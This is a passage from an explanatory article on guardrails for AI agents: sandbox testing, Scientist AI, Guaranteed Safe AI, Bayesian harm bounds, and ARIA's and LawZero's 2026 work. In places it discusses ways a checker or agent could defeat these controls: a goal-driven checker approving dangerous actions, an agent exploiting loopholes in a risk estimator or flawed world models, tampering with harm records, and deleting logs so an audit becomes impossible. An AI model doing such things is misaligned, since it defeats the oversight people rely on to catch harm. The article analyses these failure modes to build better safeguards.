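In a related test, agents answering questions about images could request simulations from a video model. They mostly used it to confirm an answer they already had. If that answer was wrong, their request could produce a plausible video that seemed to support it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. WebDreamer already does this for actions, and its program decides when to simulate and which candidate scores best. That may be why its predictions helped while optional simulations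 often did not, although the tasks also differed.

These experiments measured task success, not safety, and used models from 2024 and 2025. The November study found a similar pattern with newer models, which often changed their actions after advice but rarely made an unsafe action safe.

### Trying the action in a sandbox

For many software actions, a guardrail can copy the current state, execute the action in the copy and observe the result instead of predicting it. In SafePred's Python example, the guardrail could change the Python version in a sandboxed copy of the operating system, start the package manager and the important services, and find that they no longer work. This is more reliable than asking a language model whether they will break, provided the test includes those services.

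Robots can rarely test an action in a copy of their environment first, because nobody can copy a physical room and the people in it. Software agents can do this for edits to local files, changes to a test database or new code, if the developer can copy and reset everything the action affects. Making the copy and running the tests takes time, and the sandbox must have no connection through which the trial could change the real system.

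An email to a customer, an order on a live website or a public post affects people and computers that the developer does not control. A sandbox with a dummy mail server can show that an attachment contains passwords, but not what the recipient would do with them. It also cannot show the effects of changing privacy settings on someone else's website, because the developer has no copy of the website's server.

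Some harm also appears too late for a short sandbox trial to detect. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up log files, which makes a later audit impossible. The computer in the sandbox would still work normally right after the deletion. A prediction might identify the problem, and so might a simple rule against deleting logs.

A sensible guardrail would therefore test actions in a sandbox wherever the sandbox can copy what they affect, and use prediction only for the rest. When an action is irreversible and can't be tested in a sandbox, a forecast of zero risk is a weak reason to proceed, as the compliance report showed. The agent could ask the user first. The phone agents that Yu and colleagues tested can already ask for confirmation, but SeerGuard ends the task when it predicts a risk.

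## Proposals to block actions by their predicted probability of harm

A guardrail such as SafePred blocks an action when a language model gives it a risk score above 0.7, but nobody knows how often actions with that score cause harm. Several researchers want to replace the score with a proven limit on the probability of harm, or with a proof that the action is safe. Their proposals are meant for AI systems much more capable than today's, for which adjusting the threshold only after accidents could be disastrous.

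### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Its training would never reward it for bringing about an outcome in the world, and they call such a system non-agentic. This matters for a guardrail because a checker with its own goals might deliberately approve a dangerous action.

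As a guardrail for another AI, it would work in three steps:

1. The theory generator produces plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not damage property".
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If this probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, revised the last step. The guardrail now compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it:

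added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If harm has a 0.1% probability when the output is withheld and 0.2% when it is released, releasing it raises the log-odds by about 0.69, which is the added risk. A rise from 10% to 18% gives nearly the same added risk, although the increase in probability is 80 times as large. Comparing the risk with and without release keeps the guardrail from blocking everything in a dangerous situation, but a single threshold allows much larger increases in probability where the risk is already high. The method also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which is wrong for a car in moving traffic. An agent would need a separate safe default action, according to the 2026 paper.

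A reader commenting on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubts that the predictor would stay free of goals. The reader argues that a powerful system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its world model can lead to something like persistent goals. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the safety argument covers only the predictor, and that only a human commitment prevents somebody from building an agent around it.

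The 2026 paper responds to the first concern with a theorem:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

A predictor counts as dangerous if it would add too much risk even behind its own guardrail. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

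That number depends entirely on the errors being independent. A predictor with one general blind spot, such as for slow manipulation, could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The theorem does not assume independence, but according to the paper, nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. The paper also excludes errors that don't come from a hidden goal. For example, a driving model that fails to predict a crash because its data contain no crashes would still approve the dangerous path.

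### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier must show that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, for example with a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

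For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of rules about collisions and traffic law. The world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own components. While the car was driving, a monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a simpler backup system would take over if they didn't.

The verifier can use a proof from an untrusted AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. However, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that errors in the world model's one-step predictions limit a proved plan just as they limit an ordinary rollout. The proof removes uncertainty about the verifier's calculation, but not about whether the world model is accurate.

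"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator, the kind used in most robot and driving checks, is at Level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

### LeCun's built-in costs

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* makes the check part of the agent. The agent proposes a sequence of actions, its world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores them. The agent then revises the sequence to lower the total cost and executes the first action or first few. Part of the cost module is fixed by design, so learning cannot change it, and a trainable critic estimates costs further ahead. LeCun has since called the fixed safety terms "guardrails".

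This design doesn't need a separate checker, but a large enough gain can outweigh a safety cost, as with SafeDreamer's weighted costs. A strict limit on the cost would prevent this. The agent also searches for low-cost actions in the same model that is supposed to predict their danger, which makes model exploitation more likely.

### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore proposed to judge an action by the most pessimistic theory that the data have not made implausible. Each theory starts with a prior probability. Observations turn this into a posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to those observations. The method then works as follows:

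1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives for the action.
4. Block the action if this probability is above the threshold.

Suppose a robot is about to nudge a vase, and three theories remain:

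| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the nudge breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|
| The vase stands firmly | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| The vase is loose on its base | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| The vase is already cracked | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average risk is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.011. More than 80% of it comes from the least likely theory. If α is 5%, the method excludes that theory and the worst plausible risk is 0.02. If α is 0.5%, the method keeps all three theories and the worst plausible risk is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot may nudge the vase when α is 5% but not when α is 0.5%.

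The strength of the guarantee depends on α. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the method never drops the true theory. While the method keeps the true theory, the true risk cannot exceed the worst plausible risk.

The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true theory are rarely strong evidence against it. More precisely, the inverse of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls to δ times the prior is at most δ.

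If each theory about the vase had a prior of one-third, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.05/3, or 1.67%. A value just under this limit excludes the theory that the vase is cracked and gives a risk bound of 0.02. A 99% guarantee would require α below 0.33%, which keeps that theory and raises the bound 45-fold, to 0.9.

The method can also be less cautious than the average. If the posteriors were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, a cutoff of 5% would still give a worst plausible risk of 0.02, but the average would be 0.037 because it includes the risk under the third theory, which the cutoff excludes.

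An earlier result in the same paper doesn't need α, but it assumes that the observations are independent and come from a fixed source. The method multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and uses the theory with the highest product, which here is the cracked-vase theory. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any theory with an equal or higher product must predict at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts violates the fixed-source assumption because it keeps changing the source of its data.

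### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A list of ten zeros and ones describes each arm, and a hidden list of the same kind determines how much the arms pay on average. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and there are few enough that the agent can calculate the exact posterior probability of each one. The agent tends to pick arms it expects to pay well. The most profitable arms are also the most dangerous, because the machine explodes and ends the episode if a payout exceeds a limit.

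Results from 10,000 episodes per setting do not clearly favour the cautious rule. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. Since every theory has a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.00005, which is close to 0, where the agent can hardly act.

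Another test compared the estimated risk with the true risk. The estimate was too high, which is the safe direction, more often than the theorem requires. But for arms that really had a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. As with accuracy on rare hazards, an average over all actions is a poor measure of performance on the most dangerous ones.

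### The argument and its premises

The case for blocking actions by their probability of harm can be put as follows:

1. The true theory, or one close enough to it, is among those the system considers.
2. People can specify what counts as harm.
3. The system can compute the posteriors and harm probabilities accurately enough.
4. Enough useful actions have a risk below the threshold.

If the first three premises hold, the system will rarely execute an action whose true risk is above the threshold. Without the fourth, no one would want to use the system.

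### A true theory that nobody considered

The guarantee does not hold if the true theory has a prior of zero. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this is the normal situation outside software, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. It adds that even with such rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof would be very difficult. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly notes that the function of much human DNA and RNA is still unknown, and estimates that the necessary models would take something like a thousand years of progress.

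Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. And if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

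The last reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker's model only has to be accurate for one plan that works, while a verifier's has to cover every way an action could go wrong. The reply about uncertainty is better, but following it leads to wider bounds and more blocked actions.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it. The bound then limits the harm those theories predict, which may differ from the real harm.

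The criticism has less force for narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list requires a model of the machine, but proving that no sequence it accepts could ever harm anyone would require the biological knowledge that critics say is missing.

### What counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a substitute that works in normal use can fail once a system optimises against it, because the system may find ways to cause harm without causing complaints.

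Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare a theory in which the harm variable means that harm occurred with one in which it means that somebody recorded harm. Both predict the same data as long as the records are correct, so no amount of data can separate them. The researchers recommend keeping α low enough to retain both theories. If one of the theories also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt to tamper.

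Scientist AI extends this idea to the wording of safety rules by blocking an action that violates any plausible interpretation of a rule. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation, but not against a harm that no interpretation covers. It also blocks more actions as the number of interpretations grows.

The 2026 safety case lets designers choose the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that theirs does not have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the predictor's training. That is a good answer for a system that only makes predictions, but when the guardrail checks an agent that keeps revising rejected plans, the agent's search optimises against the definition.

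A partial definition of harm is useful for many machines. A robot can have a limit on contact force, and a medical device can have a maximum dose. These limits don't cover every harm, but people can inspect them and argue about what is missing.

### Computing the probabilities

The slot machine's 1,024 theories can be listed and compared exactly, but useful theories of a household or a computer network would be far too large for this. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the difficulty is fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The cases that occur in practice may still be solvable, so a guardrail could work if it blocked any action it could not check in time.

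Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior. In their 2025 paper, they compare this to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, where the mapper may get the height of a known peak slightly wrong or miss a peak entirely. For errors in height, they suggest putting a confidence interval around each estimated risk and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. They also expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

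Missing a peak entirely is the more serious problem. If the network never generates the theory that the vase is cracked, the posterior probabilities of the other two theories become 0.909 and 0.091, and the average risk falls from 0.011 to 0.002. A confidence interval based on the known theories would not reveal that one is missing. Including every theory that human scientists have already proposed, as the 2025 paper recommends, would help with known hazards but not with new ones.

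An agent could also exploit errors in an approximate risk estimate. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator. A formal verifier is less vulnerable to this because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the agent found it. But the agent could still search for plans that are provably safe only because the world model is wrong.

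### Letting useful actions through

The fourth premise fails if the guardrail blocks nearly everything, as the cautious rule did in the slot-machine test when α was low. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that harmless actions are dangerous. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to give the system evidence against such theories.

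Observation can help too. Suppose the robot inspects the vase under a bright light, which misses a crack half the time and never shows one that isn't there. If two independent looks reveal no crack, the posterior of the cracked vase falls from 1% to about 0.25%. With α at 0.5%, the worst plausible risk then drops from 0.9 to 0.02. But some theories differ only in what happens when the robot acts. If the crack is invisible, the robot would have to nudge the vase to learn about it.

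The trade-off gets harder as the number of actions grows, because the threshold limits the risk of each action and many small risks add up. In the slot-machine test, 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion in 93% of episodes. To keep its total daily risk below 1%, a robot that performs 1,000 independent actions a day can allow a risk of about 0.001% per action. The nudge would exceed this limit even if it were certain that the vase stood firmly. The 2026 safety case has the same gap, because it has to assume that individually acceptable outputs remain acceptable together.

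A designer could reserve the strict check for irreversible actions and apply a simpler rule to the rest. Deciding which actions are irreversible also requires a prediction, though often an easier one.

### What exists in 2026

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). The full system is still a design. Its training data would have to distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain human statements instead of imitating them. The 2026 safety case lists requirements for converting data into this form but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

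The slot machine is the only experiment in the 2024 paper. The 2025 plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term. Other groups have built and tested roughly similar guardrails, but the risk scores these produce are not posterior probabilities, so the bound does not apply to them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also says critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

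The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) sponsored Guaranteed Safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of an agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits, and to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain. In May 2026, Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application.

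Security software suits these methods because its world model is mostly code. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA still plans to move on to physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices, but the Safeguarded AI programme ends in 2027. The programme's main goal is no longer to build a gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent.

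Work on LeCun's design has progressed furthest in planning. His proposed world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts latent states instead of images, and several groups have used JEPAs to control simulated robots and to score driving paths. The JEPA planners that Tian and colleagues tested have no guardrail cost, and their searches sometimes replaced a working plan with one that failed. A guardrail cost, such as a fixed cost for broken vases, would depend on the same predictions.
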